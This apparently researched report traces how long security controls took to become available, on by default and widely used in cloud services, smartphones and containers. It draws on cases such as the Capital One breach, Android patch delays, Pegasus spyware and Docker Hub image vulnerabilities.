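Capital One says the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for a credit card. The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The theft took place on 22 and 23 March, but the bank found out only after an outside researcher reported the misconfiguration on 17 July. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*, the intruder had built a tool to search for misconfigured Amazon accounts and took data from more than 30 organisations, including Capital One.

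Amazon and two US senators disagreed about who was to blame for the Capital One breach. In CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Amazon's security chief blamed the firewall that Capital One had misconfigured and the broad permissions it had set. He said that request forgery "was not the primary factor" and that the intruder might have got the data another way. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden replied that Google had included a mandatory protection against forged requests since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. They added that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack on Amazon's service in 2014.

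Both accounts fit the known facts. Capital One made the mistakes, and Amazon's design made them more damaging than they would probably have been on a rival's cloud. Google's customers had the protection six years before Amazon's did, so the lag for this control depends on the provider as well as on the dates chosen.

Amazon released a second version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, on 19 November 2019, about four months after the breach became public (AWS, *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service*, 2019). Before asking for credentials, a program must request a secret token with a PUT request, a type of web request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The token expires after at most six hours and normally can't leave the server. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* argues that this design works better than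 checking each request for a fixed label, because attackers can often add the label themselves.

Amazon called the old version "fully secure" in the same post and left it on by default because some customers' programs relied on it. An attacker could still use it unless the customer turned it off. SecureWorld reported that Amazon also promised to scan for customers' misconfigured firewalls.

Customers were slow to require the new version. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports found that 7% of EC2 servers enforced it in 2022, 21% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025, the latest year published. In 2024 the average organisation enforced it on 47% of its servers, compared with 32% of servers overall, so organisations with many servers must have lagged behind those with fewer.

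Compatibility with old software explains only part of the delay. In 2024, 70% of servers had used only the new version for two weeks. Datadog reckons that their owners could therefore have turned off the old one without breaking anything, but more than half of those owners had not. Recently launched servers were more likely to enforce the new version, at 42% compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

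Amazon has changed its defaults gradually. In November 2023 it began using only the new version for servers launched through the console's quick-start option, and AWS (2023) said that server types released from mid-2024 would do the same. In March 2024, AWS (2024) announced that customers could opt to make the new version the default for all new servers in an account. Tafani-Dereeper wrote in 2025 that new servers often still accepted both versions. Customers can now forbid the old version across an account, but AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* explains that this does not affect servers already using it.

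### What other companies sold

Separate companies began selling cloud protection before most of these controls existed. Dome9's firewall (2010) kept the network ports that administrators use closed and opened one only when somebody needed it. This left fewer ways into a server, but it wouldn't have protected a public bucket, which anyone can read without entering the customer's servers.

Evident.io (2013) and RedLock (2015) sold products that connected to a customer's cloud account, read its settings through the provider's interface and compared them with a list of rules, such as one against public buckets. Customers didn't have to install anything on each server. The industry later named this category cloud security posture management. Both companies also advertised help with compliance, since many customers had to show auditors that they followed such rules. In 2018 Palo Alto Networks,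 a large security company, bought both, and its competitor Check Point bought Dome9.

These products could produce long lists of problems without showing which ones mattered. Many servers are open to the internet for good reason, and many have a software flaw or more permissions than they need. Datadog found excessive permissions on more than 18% of EC2 servers in 2024. The danger is greatest when one server has all three problems, as at Capital One, where there was a misconfigured firewall instead of a software flaw.

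Orca Security (2019) and Wiz (2020) built products to find such combinations. They copy a server's disk through the provider's interface and search the copy for vulnerable software and stored passwords, again without installing anything on the server. Wiz also records how servers, permissions and data are connected, so it can trace a route from the internet to a sensitive file. Other companies have since adopted the idea. Datadog's product, for example, alerts users to public servers that still run the old metadata service and are open to request forgery.

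Wiz reached $100 million in annual revenue within 18 months. By the time it started, large firms were sure they would use the cloud and mainly wanted to see what they had there. In March 2025, Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, the largest purchase of a cybersecurity company to date.

Organizations don't always promptly fix the problems they find, however. Malhotra and Massimi describe a healthcare provider that had a posture management product and knew its storage buckets were misconfigured. Budget limits and poor coordination between departments delayed the repairs, and a breach exposed patient data.

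### How long the controls took

The table uses whole calendar years. For products from other companies, it uses the year the company was founded, so those products became available to customers somewhat later than the table shows.

| Control and marker | Date reached | Lag from public launch (2006) | Lag from use by half of large EU firms (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logins and permissions: control available | 2010–2011 | 4–5 years | 6–7 years early |
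| Activity logs: control available | 2013 | 7 years | 4 years early |
| Activity logs: safe by default and majority coverage | 2017 | 11 years | 0 years |
| Public storage block: control available | 2018 | 12 years | 1 year |
| Public storage block: safe by default | 2018–2023 | 12–17 years | 1–6 years |
| Public storage block: majority coverage | 2018–2023 | 12–17 years | 1–6 years |
| Safer metadata service: control available | 2019 | 13 years | 2 years |
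| Safer metadata service: safe by default | 2023 or later | 17 years or more | 6 years or more |
| Safer metadata service: majority coverage | 2025 or later | 19 years or more | 8 years or more |
| Products from other companies: control available | 2010–2020 | 4–14 years | 7 years early to 3 years |

The majority coverage dates for the storage block and the metadata service come from data on Datadog's customers, who are probably more careful than the average cloud user. The start date for the metadata service is also debatable. The service could not give out credentials of this kind until June 2012, when Amazon introduced them for servers. Counting from then shortens the wait for a control from 13 years to 7.

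How long cloud security took depends on whether you count Amazon's own controls or separate products. Products that looked for public buckets became available between about 2013 and 2015, three to five years before Amazon offered a way to block public access. Amazon acted first on stolen server credentials, releasing the safer metadata service in 2019, a year before Wiz started.

The separate products have no safe-by-default date. Wiz had signed up a quarter of the 100 largest US companies within its first 18 months, but nobody has published how many of the world's cloud accounts such products protect, so it is unknown whether or when they reached majority coverage.

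## How long did mobile security take?

Apple and Google built protection against malicious apps into their phone systems almost from the start. Phone owners therefore had fewer security choices to make than cloud customers, who had to choose many of their own settings and often chose badly. Other controls took years longer, and many Android phones still don't get patches, the updates that fix software flaws.

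### When did people adopt smartphones?

Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007. The first Android phone followed in September 2008, according to *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019). Google develops the Android operating system, and other manufacturers adapt it. Few people were exposed at first. MacRumors' *Apple Sells 1 Million iPhones, 10 Million Apps Downloaded in First Weekend* (2008) reported that Apple took 74 days to sell a million of the original iPhones but only three days to sell a million of the second model.

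In Pew Research Center surveys, 46% of American adults had a smartphone in early 2012 and 56% had one in May 2013. Half of the world's population had one roughly a decade later, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. The lags below are measured from each system's launch and from 2013.

Counting from 2007 makes Apple and Google look slightly faster than they were, since Nokia and BlackBerry had already sold smartphones for years. *Steve Jobs* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007) reprints an October 2007 letter in which Apple's chief executive wrote that serious viruses had already spread between other makers' phones. Apple and Google could learn from those attacks and from decades of security problems on personal computers.

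### Sandboxing, code signing and store review

On a traditional personal computer, a torch app could secretly copy its user's banking data, because it could read any file that the user can. Sandboxing prevents this by confining each app to its own data.

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that Android keeps apps apart with a method from the age of time-sharing. Android gives every app its own user ID, as if each were a different person sharing the computer. The core of the operating system then stops a torch app from opening the banking app's folder. If the torch app requests the phone's location, the location service first checks whether that user ID has permission.

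Code signing lets the phone check who vouches for an app. The signer attaches a digital signature, and the phone verifies it before installing or running the code. If anyone has altered the code since it was signed, the signature no longer matches. On an iPhone, the signature must trace back to Apple. Android developers sign with their own keys, so the signature shows that an update comes from the same developer as the original app, but not that anyone has vetted the app or the update.

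In store review, staff or software at the company that runs the store check each app before users can download it and reject those that seem harmful.

The first iPhone had none of these protections. ISE, a security consultancy, found in July 2007 that the phone relied heavily on barring outside apps, and that all its important programs ran with administrative privileges. Charlie Miller, who worked there, broke into the phone through its web browser within weeks of the launch. Miller recalled in Threatpost's *Five Years Later, the iPhone’s Legacy is Secure* (2012) that an attacker who took over the browser controlled everything else too. An update in early 2008 moved most apps to a less powerful account. But those apps all shared one account, so a flaw in one app still exposed the others, according to Cult of Mac.

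Apple opened its App Store on 10 July 2008 with more than 500 apps and released the iPhone 2.0 software a day later, according to Apple's *iPhone 3G on Sale Tomorrow* (2008). The iPhone Wiki's *Sandbox* dates sandboxing to that software, and Levin's *Code Signing* dates mandatory signing to about the time the store opened. Apple supported installing apps only through the store. The controls came a year after the phone, but at about the same time as the third-party apps that made them necessary.

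Miller thought mandatory signing made the biggest difference, because it also hampers attackers who don't use the store. An attacker who breaks in through the browser normally wants to load their own program. The iPhone does not run unsigned code, so the attacker has to build the attack from pieces of code already on the phone, and loses control when the phone restarts.

Android had its sandbox from the first phone, but store review came later. Lockheimer (2012) announced Bouncer in *Android and Security*, after it had already been in use during 2011. The service ran each app on Google's computers and watched for hidden malicious behaviour, but developers still didn't need approval to publish. Google introduced human review before publication only around March 2015, when Kim (2015) announced it in *Creating Better User Experiences on Google Play*. Android owners can also install apps from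 outside Google's store, which Mayrhofer and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe as a deliberate choice.

The early Android sandbox also had gaps. Programs with full administrative rights were effectively outside it, and an app could accidentally leave its files open to other apps. In 2014, Android 5 extended stricter rules, which apps cannot override, to all programs outside the system's core.

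### Controls that came later

Mobile device management lets a company remotely set rules for its employees' phones, such as requiring a passcode, and erase lost phones. The iPhone could do a little of this from July 2008, when it gained support for Microsoft's office email system. Google added basic management functions to Android in May 2010, and Apple added a dedicated management interface to the iPhone that June. From 2014, Android owners could keep work apps in a separate area managed by their company. Apple and Google built these interfaces, but other companies sold most of the products that used them.

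Encryption of stored data took longer to become a default. The iPhone 3GS, released in 2009, was the first iPhone with encryption hardware (Monti, 2010), but the phone could unlock most of its data without the owner's passcode. Apple let apps tie data to the passcode from 2010. In September 2014 it began doing this by default for most personal data, and then said it could no longer extract that data for the police.

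Android phones offered optional encryption from 2011. Google announced in 2014 that new phones would encrypt by default, but then left the decision to manufacturers because encryption noticeably slowed some phones. Google required encryption on most new phones in 2015 and on all new phones in 2019.

Android's permission prompts also changed in 2015. Until then, an app listed all the permissions it requested before installation, and the owner had to accept them all or do without the app. Mayrhofer and colleagues write that users were not equipped to make that decision before installation. Since Android 6, a torch app has had to ask for access to the owner's contacts when it first tries to read them, and the owner can refuse and still use the light. iPhone apps have needed permission to read the owner's location since 2008, but they could read contacts without permission until 2012.

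Apple was also slow to add some defenses against expert attackers. It did not introduce address randomisation until iOS 4.3, according to LinuxSecurity's *Pwn2Own 2011* (2011). Address randomisation loads code at unpredictable places in memory, which makes it harder for attackers to reuse that code.

In July 2015 researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws in the part of Android that handles video. An attacker could take over some phones by sending a video message, even if the owner never opened it. The flaws were present on 95% of Android devices. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) calls these devices "compromised", but having the flaws does not mean they were attacked. Google began publishing monthly security bulletins in August 2015. Samsung followed in October and LG in May 2016.

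### Why Android patches arrived late

Apple designs the iPhone, writes its operating system and sends updates straight to every model it supports. By Apple's count, 74% of its mobile devices ran iOS 7 in December 2013, less than three months after its release. Fortune (2016) reported that Android 6 had reached 2.3% of Android devices about five months after its release.

An Android patch passes through more companies. Google combines code from many outside projects with its own. Chipmakers supply software for their hardware, and each phone manufacturer then adapts the result to its own models. A mobile operator may test and change it again before customers get it. Any of these companies can delay a patch, and a manufacturer has little to gain from spending money on patches for a phone it has already sold.

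*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) found that, on average, 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one of 11 critical vulnerabilities between July 2011 and July 2015. The study compared the Android version each device ran on each day with the 11 vulnerabilities, which affected Android regardless of manufacturer. The data came from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app.

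That percentage excludes devices that ran a vulnerable version but had received an update that could have contained the fix. Counting them as protected would lower the figure. On the other hand, the figure may be too low because the volunteers' phones ran somewhat newer software than those in Google's own counts, and Thomas and colleagues ignored flaws specific to one manufacturer. They also stress that a vulnerable phone has not necessarily been attacked.

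The average device received only 1.26 updates a year. Manufacturers seem to have caused most of the delay. A new Android version took 350 days to reach half of all devices, but once it appeared on any phone of a given model, half of the phones of that model had it within 30 days, so most owners were willing to install it. Even among Google's Nexus phones, which got updates directly from Google, only 39% were free of the known critical flaws on average, compared with 10% of other phones.

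Google redesigned Android in 2017 to shorten the process. Version 8 put a stable boundary between the operating system and the chip maker's software, so a manufacturer could update one without waiting for a new version of the other. From 2019, Google could also update some parts of the system through its app store, without involving the manufacturer.

Even with these changes, the timing of updates still differed notably by manufacturer, type of device and region, according to *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 567,000 update records from 2014 to 2024, covering 904 devices from six manufacturers in 98 countries. It also found that attackers could exploit about 90% of the vulnerabilities on unpatched devices with little difficulty and without any action by the owner.

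### How many Android phones get patches now?

Google's October 2026 security fixes cover Android 14 and later, according to *Google issues Android security updates* (Arntz, 2026). That month, 43.6% of active devices ran older versions, according to *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026). The count covers devices that contacted Google's app store within a seven-day period, so it misses most phones in China, where that store isn't available.

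Therefore, 56.4% of devices run a version that Google still patches. This figure isn't comparable with the 12.3% of devices that the Cambridge study found to be protected, because Thomas and colleagues checked whether a phone was free of particular flaws, while the 2026 figure covers every phone whose version has a patch available. Some of those phones are still waiting for their manufacturers to release the patch, and Arntz notes that Samsung updates several models only once a quarter. The share with the latest patch must be lower than 56.4%, but Google doesn't publish it.

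The figure also depends on when Google ends support. heise's *Android 13* (2026) reports that patches for that version stopped in early March 2026. Android 13 still ran on 11.8% of devices in October, so if Google had kept supporting it, the share on a supported version would have been about 68%. According to heise, Google has also delivered most patches quarterly since July 2025, instead of on the monthly schedule that followed Stagefright. Phones on older versions can still receive updates to the parts of Android that Google updates through its store.

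A feature built into a version of Android spreads as people replace their phones. In the full version figures in *超越所有前代！Android 16用这个数据证明了它是最成功的安卓系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, 99.8% of devices run Android 6 or later, which has permission prompts at first use. But manufacturers have to keep patching a phone for as long as people use it, because one that was fully patched in February can be exposed in April.

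iPhone owners also keep some old software in use, but not for as long. Luu, a programmer who compared the two systems a few years after Stagefright, estimated that the oldest 1% of iPhone software was a little over two years old, about half the age of its Android equivalent.

### Harmful apps and targeted spyware

Slow patching did not lead to widespread infection by malicious apps, at least among people who used Google's store. Lockheimer reported that potentially malicious downloads from the store fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, while security companies were warning that such apps were increasing. According to Google's later annual reviews, under 0.15% of phones with apps only from its store had a harmful app installed in 2014, and 0.08% did in 2018. The 2018 share was 0.68% for phones that also had apps from elsewhere.

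These are Google's figures about its own store, and Google decides which apps count as harmful. Its definition changed over the years, and downloads aren't the same as infected phones, so the figures don't form a single trend. A small share can still be a large number of phones, since 0.08% of a billion is 800,000. But malicious apps seem to have stayed uncommon, and mobile malware is also rare in breach reports.

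The controls did much less against spyware that governments buy to watch particular people. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received iPhone text messages with a link that promised news about torture in prisons. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout found that the link led to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Opening the link would have exploited three flaws that Apple didn't know about. The first let the attacker run code in the browser, and the others gave that code control of the core of the operating system, which enforces the sandbox. The spyware could then have read his messages and listened through the microphone.

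Store review could not stop Pegasus, because nobody submitted it to a store. Apple's control over updates did help, and the company released a patch about ten days after the researchers reported the flaws. But spyware sellers find or buy new flaws. In 2021 Citizen Lab described a version of Pegasus that infected iPhones through iMessage without the user clicking anything. In 2023 Amnesty International published a technical study of Predator, a competing product that also works on Android.

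Apple responded in September 2022 with Lockdown Mode, which blocks most kinds of message attachments and other features that attackers have exploited. Google added a comparable mode to Android in 2025. Both modes are off by default and make the phone less convenient to use. Lockdown Mode arrived 15 years after the iPhone's launch and six years after the discovery of Pegasus in 2016.

### The lag on iPhone and Android

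The tables again count in whole calendar years. "All markers" means that a control met all three markers within the dates given.

**iPhone**

| Control and marker | Date reached | Lag from public launch (2007) | Lag from use by half of US adults (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing, code signing and store review: all markers | 2008 | 1 year | 5 years early |
| Device management: control available | 2008–2010 | 1–3 years | 3–5 years early |
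| Permission prompts: all markers | 2008–2012 | 1–5 years | 1–5 years early |
| Encryption: control available | 2009–2010 | 2–3 years | 3–4 years early |
| Encryption: safe by default | 2014 | 7 years | 1 year |
| Encryption: majority coverage | 2014–2016 | 7–9 years | 1–3 years |
| Prompt updates: control available | 2007 | 0 years | 6 years early |
| Prompt updates: majority coverage | 2011–2013 | 4–6 years | 0–2 years early |
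| Lockdown Mode: control available | 2022 | 15 years | 9 years |

**Android**

| Control and marker | Date reached | Lag from public launch (2008) | Lag from use by half of US adults (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing: all markers | 2008 | 0 years | 5 years early |
| Scanning and review in Google's store: all markers | 2011–2015 | 3–7 years | 2 years early to 2 years |
| Device management: control available | 2010–2014 | 2–6 years | 3 years early to 1 year |
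| Encryption: control available | 2011 | 3 years | 2 years early |
| Encryption: safe by default | 2014–2019 | 6–11 years | 1–6 years |
| Encryption: majority coverage | 2017–2021 | 9–13 years | 4–8 years |
| Permission prompts at first use: available and safe by default | 2015 | 7 years | 2 years |
| Permission prompts at first use: majority coverage | 2017–2018 | 9–10 years | 4–5 years |
| Regular patches: control available | 2010–2015 | 2–7 years | 3 years early to 2 years |
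| Regular patches: majority coverage | 2016 or later | 8 years or more | 3 years or more |
| Anti-spyware mode: control available | 2025 | 17 years | 12 years |

Some of the majority dates are estimates. iPhone encryption protects little without a passcode, and many owners set one only after fingerprint readers made unlocking easier, so the range for iPhone encryption extends to 2016. The range for iPhone updates starts when owners no longer needed a computer to install them. Android versions with permission prompts at first use reached half of devices in late 2017, but some older apps could avoid the prompts until Google tightened its store rules in 2018. The range for Android encryption ends in 2021, when about half of devices ran Android 10 or later. Buyers of Google's own phones could get regular patches from 2010 and monthly patches from 2015.

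Android's dates matter more than the iPhone's for phone users as a whole, because Android had 74.6% of the world smartphone market in May 2020, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021).

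## How long did container security take?

A company that rents a server in the cloud still has to install its programs, each of which needs particular versions of many other files. A container packages a program with those files, so it runs the same way on a developer's laptop as on a rented server. All the containers on a server share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and what each program may do.

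A container starts from a stored package called an image. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes how developers usually build an image, upload it to a registry and start as many containers from it as they need. To update a program, they destroy the running container and start another from a new image. Patching therefore becomes mainly the job of the developers who build images rather than the staff who run the servers.

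Kubernetes is free software that runs large numbers of containers. It picks a server for each container and can start a replacement when one fails. Its developers published the first code on 6 June 2014 and version 1.0 on 21 July 2015, according to the project's own history (Kubernetes, 2024).

Docker, the tool that made containers popular, came out in March 2013, but Berkus (2014), in *A report from the first DockerCon*, dates containers on Linux to 2005. The lags below start in 2013 because few programmers used containers before Docker made them easy to use. Counting from 2005 would add eight years to every lag.

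### Why a shared kernel isolates less

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. This is slow and takes up space. On Berkus's laptop, a database in a virtual machine used about 2 gigabytes and took a couple of minutes to start, while the same database in a container used about 200 megabytes and started in under five seconds.

A virtual machine is harder to escape than a container, however. An attacker who controls everything inside a virtual machine still has to break through the software that imitates the hardware. Containers on a server share one kernel, and an attacker inside any of them can send requests straight to it, so one kernel flaw may expose them all.

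Docker promised "strong guarantees of isolation" on its homepage at launch, according to Changelog's *Docker from dotCloud is now open source* (2013). In June 2014, someone published a program online that could break out of a Docker container. Docker's latest version at the time already blocked the program, but the company warned that it did not claim to contain untrusted programs running with administrator rights, according to a reader's comment on an article by Berkus. Google was more cautious from the start. One of its engineers said at a conference that Google started over two billion containers a week and ran them inside virtual machines.

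### When did organisations adopt containers?

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, publishes the longest series of surveys. Its *Cloud Native Survey 2020* (2020) reports that in March 2016, 23% of respondents used containers in production (for real work, not only tests). The share was 73% in 2018 and 92% in 2020. It probably passed half during 2016, because CNCF (2017) found that production use of Kubernetes nearly tripled between March and November of that year.

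These respondents were not typical. Google collected the March 2016 figure from people already interested in Kubernetes, and the November figure came from about 170 people at a Kubernetes conference. CNCF (2017) put production use at 75% in December 2017. That year, NIST's *Security Assurance for Linux Containers* described containers as "now slowly finding adoption in production environments".

A survey from outside CNCF gives a later date. Enterprise Strategy Group's *The Maturation of Cloud-native Security*, published in March 2021, found that 77% of organisations used containers in production, but about 70% of those had done so for less than two years. On these figures, about 24% of organisations used containers in production in early 2019 and 55% a year later, so usage reached 50% around the end of 2019. The lags below use both 2016 and 2019.

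### Scanners, permissions and rules

Twistlock and Aqua Security, two of the first companies to specialise in container security, both started in 2015. That August, Docker introduced image signing, which lets a server refuse images that a trusted publisher hasn't signed, but users had to turn it on. In November, CoreOS, which made software for running containers, released Clair, a free scanner that lists the software packages in an image and looks each one up in catalogues of known flaws. *A study of security vulnerabilities on Docker Hub* (acolyer, 2017) reports that Docker announced its own scanning service in May 2016.

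Administrators give commands to Kubernetes through a central interface. In many early clusters (groups of servers under one Kubernetes system), any program running inside could use that interface too. Role-based access control (RBAC) limits each person or program to certain actions, such as reading logs but not starting containers. It became a beta feature in March 2017 (Sinha, 2017, *Kubernetes 1.6*) and was stable in the release of 28 September (eWEEK, 2017). Chiang (2017) wrote in *Using RBAC, Generally Available in Kubernetes v1.8* that many clusters had enabled it by default since the beta.

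NIST published SP 800-190, *Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), three days before that release, after drafts in April and July. Morello worked at Twistlock, so a specialist company was helping to write official guidance about two years after it started.

Rules for pods took longer to settle. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, usually one container or a few that work together, and it can request dangerous privileges such as access to the server's own files. In 2016 Kubernetes gained optional rules to refuse such requests. Administrators found them confusing, and the project removed them in its August 2022 release, which also made their replacement stable. The replacement has three levels of strictness, and Kubernetes applies the loosest, which forbids nothing, unless an administrator chooses another.

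### Root in the container, root on the server

Linux identifies each user by a number, and the administrator, root, is number 0. When a program runs as root in a container, the server's kernel also treats it as user 0. Docker has withheld most of root's special powers from containers since 2014. But as Kubernetes (2026) explains, an attacker who breaks out of a container running as root is also root on the server (the host).

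A user namespace prevents this by giving the container its own set of user numbers. Root is still user 0 inside the container, but the kernel might treat it as user 100,000 outside, an account with no rights over the rest of the server.

Docker has offered user namespaces since February 2016. Contributors proposed them for Kubernetes at about the same time, but the feature became stable only in April 2026. File ownership was one of the main obstacles. Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file in a container's attached storage, which made containers with a lot of data very slow to start. Linux later added a way to translate owner IDs without changing the files.

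Pods still don't use user namespaces unless somebody adds a line to their configuration. A related feature, which runs Kubernetes's own programs on each server without root privileges, reached beta in September 2026, according to Kubernetes's *Posts in 2026* (2026).

The maintainers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and most Kubernetes clusters, disclosed three serious flaws in November 2025. An attacker who got a specially prepared container to run could use them to write to protected kernel settings and take over the server. The maintainers released patches and recommended user namespaces, which block the worst forms of the attack. Kubernetes had offered user namespaces without special setup since April 2025, but they protected only pods that had opted in.

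In 2016 Docker added a default security filter that blocked several dozen kernel requests ordinary programs rarely need. Kubernetes switched this filter off for the containers it ran, and a setting to restore it across a whole server became stable only in 2023.

### What researchers found on Docker Hub

By default, Docker looks for images on Docker Hub, a public registry that opened in June 2014. Anyone can upload an image there, and Docker's staff and trusted outsiders maintain a small set of official ones. Most developers start from someone else's image and add their own program, so they inherit any flaws in the original.

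Banyan's *Over 30% of Official Images in Docker Hub*, an early company study, found serious known flaws in more than 30% of official images and about 40% of the others. Shu, Gu and Enck (2017), in *A Study of Security Vulnerabilities on Docker Hub*, examined 356,218 images. Docker Hub had no full list of community images, so they generated five million possible names and looked each one up. They used Clair to scan the images they found in April 2016.

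Counting all versions, the images had an average of more than 180 known vulnerabilities each. The newest versions had fewer, with a median of 76 for official images and 153 for community images, but over 80% of the newest official images still had at least one high-severity flaw. Images inherited an average of 80 or more vulnerabilities from the image they were built on, which suggests that developers often added their own software without updating what was already there.

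In 2020 Liu and colleagues collected 2.2 million images for *Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub*. They found 42 malicious ones and concluded that patching was "significantly delayed or even ignored".

Ten years after Shu's scan, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) asked the same question in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*. They ranked each image by its own downloads plus those of the images built on it, and scanned the top 52,895, which account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads. Of these images, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability and 93.4% had a critical one. The most popular images were no safer than the rest. About 79% specified no user other than root, so their programs run as root by default.

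The median image in 2026 had 885 findings, but images haven't necessarily become several times worse since 2016. Kapelinski and colleagues added up the results of three vulnerability scanners without removing duplicates, and researchers have catalogued many more flaws in the meantime. All three scanners reported the same flaw in only 2.7% of cases, and the best of them found about two-thirds of the total.

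A known flaw in an image isn't necessarily dangerous, since the container may never run the faulty program. Another scanner in the study flagged possible passwords or keys in 76.9% of images. The team checked 1,100 of these by hand and judged only three plausibly real. Still, scanners have been available for over a decade, and the share of images with known flaws shows no sign of falling.

Repairs are slow because fixing an original image doesn't fix the images already built on it. The maintainer of each of those images has to rebuild it, much as each Android manufacturer has to adapt Google's patches, and companies then have to replace their running containers. A 2026 flaw in zlib, a widely used compression library, was present in 23,726 of the scanned images, and more than 1.1 million other images inherited it from them. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings,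 compared with 1,085 for older ones.

### The open console at Tesla

In February 2018 RedLock, a company that checked cloud settings, reported that Tesla had left a Kubernetes console open to the internet without a password. Intruders used it to run cryptocurrency-mining software on Tesla's servers. They kept the processor load low and hid the address of their mining server, which made them harder to notice. One pod also contained credentials for Tesla's Amazon account that gave access to a storage bucket with vehicle data. Tesla said it fixed the problem within hours of learning about it, and that the data seemed to come only from test cars used by its engineers.

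The intruders didn't need to escape from a container or exploit a software flaw. Role-based access had been stable for almost five months, and new versions of the console had stopped receiving full administrator rights by default in autumn 2017. Older installations kept those rights until somebody changed them.

Misconfiguration is still common. Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026) surveyed 600 IT professionals at companies with at least 100 employees in August and September 2025. In the previous year, 78% had dealt with a misconfiguration and about 40% with unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Red Hat sells container security products. Its headline figure, that 97% of organisations had at least one incident, includes cases where a company only detected a known vulnerability in its own software, so companies with good scanners would report more incidents.

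In the same survey, about 74% of organisations had tools to manage identities and access, while 49% signed and verified their images, ten years after Docker introduced signing.

### Did protection come sooner than in the cloud?

Kubernetes launched a year after Docker, so counting from its launch would shorten the first lag by a year for controls in the table that exist only in Kubernetes.

| Control and marker | Date reached | Lag from Docker's launch (2013) | Lag from use by half of CNCF respondents (2016) | Lag from use by half in the wider survey (2019) |
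|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on root's powers in Docker: available and safe by default | 2014 | 1 year | 2 years early | 5 years early |
| Scanners and specialist products: control available | 2015–2016 | 2–3 years | 0–1 year early | 3–4 years early |
| Image signing: control available | 2015 | 2 years | 1 year early | 4 years early |
| Image signing: majority coverage | 2025 or later | 12 years or more | 9 years or more | 6 years or more |
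| Role-based access: control available | 2017 | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years early |
| Role-based access: safe by default | 2017–2018 | 4–5 years | 1–2 years | 1–2 years early |
| Role-based access: majority coverage | 2017–2025 | 4–12 years | 1–9 years | 2 years early to 6 years |
| Pod security rules: control available | 2016–2022 | 3–9 years | 0–6 years | 3 years early to 3 years |
| Pod security rules: safe by default | Not by 2026 | Over 13 years | Over 10 years | Over 7 years |
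| User namespaces: control available | 2016–2026 | 3–13 years | 0–10 years | 3 years early to 7 years |
| User namespaces: safe by default | Not by 2026 | Over 13 years | Over 10 years | Over 7 years |

The dates for majority coverage are rough because they rely on Red Hat's count of organisations, not containers. Red Hat's question about identity tools also covered more than role-based access in Kubernetes. The range for user namespaces runs from Docker's first version of the feature to the stable version in Kubernetes.

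Companies specializing in container security started about two years after Docker's launch, while cloud security specialists started at least four years after Amazon opened its cloud. But containers also spread faster. Dome9 was selling cloud protection seven years before half of large European firms used the cloud, while Twistlock and Aqua had a head start of only one to four years on container adoption.

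Some defaults also came sooner. Many clusters had role-based access on by default within four or five years of Docker's launch, whereas basic activity logging on Amazon's cloud took 11 years to become a default. User namespaces have already taken longer than that, and turning them on for everyone would be difficult because some pods manage the server itself and need real root access.

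## How long were the lags overall, and do breach records agree?

The table below covers all four platforms. The years after each platform's name are when it launched publicly and when half of the relevant population was using it. Each date range runs from the earliest to the latest point at which any control in the preceding sections may have met the marker. "Or more" and "over" mean that at least one control may still not have met it.

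| Platform | Marker | Dates reached | Lag from public launch | Lag from use by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web (1991; 2000) | Control available | 1995–2000 | 4–9 years | 5 years early to 0 years |
| Web | Safe by default | 2005–2025 | 14–34 years | 5–25 years |
| Web | Majority coverage | 2010–2025 | 19–34 years | 10–25 years |
| Cloud (2006; 2017) | Control available | 2010–2020 | 4–14 years | 7 years early to 3 years |
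| Cloud | Safe by default | 2017–2023 or later | 11 to 17 years or more | 0 to 6 years or more |
| Cloud | Majority coverage | 2017–2025 or later | 11 to 19 years or more | 0 to 8 years or more |
| Mobile (2007–2008; 2013) | Control available | 2007–2025 | 0–17 years | 6 years early to 12 years |
| Mobile | Safe by default | 2008–2019 | 0–11 years | 5 years early to 6 years |
| Mobile | Majority coverage | 2008–2021 or later | 0 to 13 years or more | 5 years early to 8 years or more |
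| Containers (2013; 2016 or 2019) | Control available | 2014–2026 | 1–13 years | 5 years early to 10 years |
| Containers | Safe by default | 2014 to not yet | 1 to over 13 years | 5 years early to over 10 years |
| Containers | Majority coverage | 2017–2025 or later | 4 to 12 years or more | 2 years early to 9 years or more |

The lags in the cloud's first row are counted from 2006, when Amazon opened its cloud. The first controls (separate logins and Dome9's firewall) date from 2010 and the last, Wiz, from 2020, so the lag was 4 to 14 years. Half of large European firms used the cloud by about 2017. Measured from that year, the first controls were 7 years early and Wiz was 3 years late.

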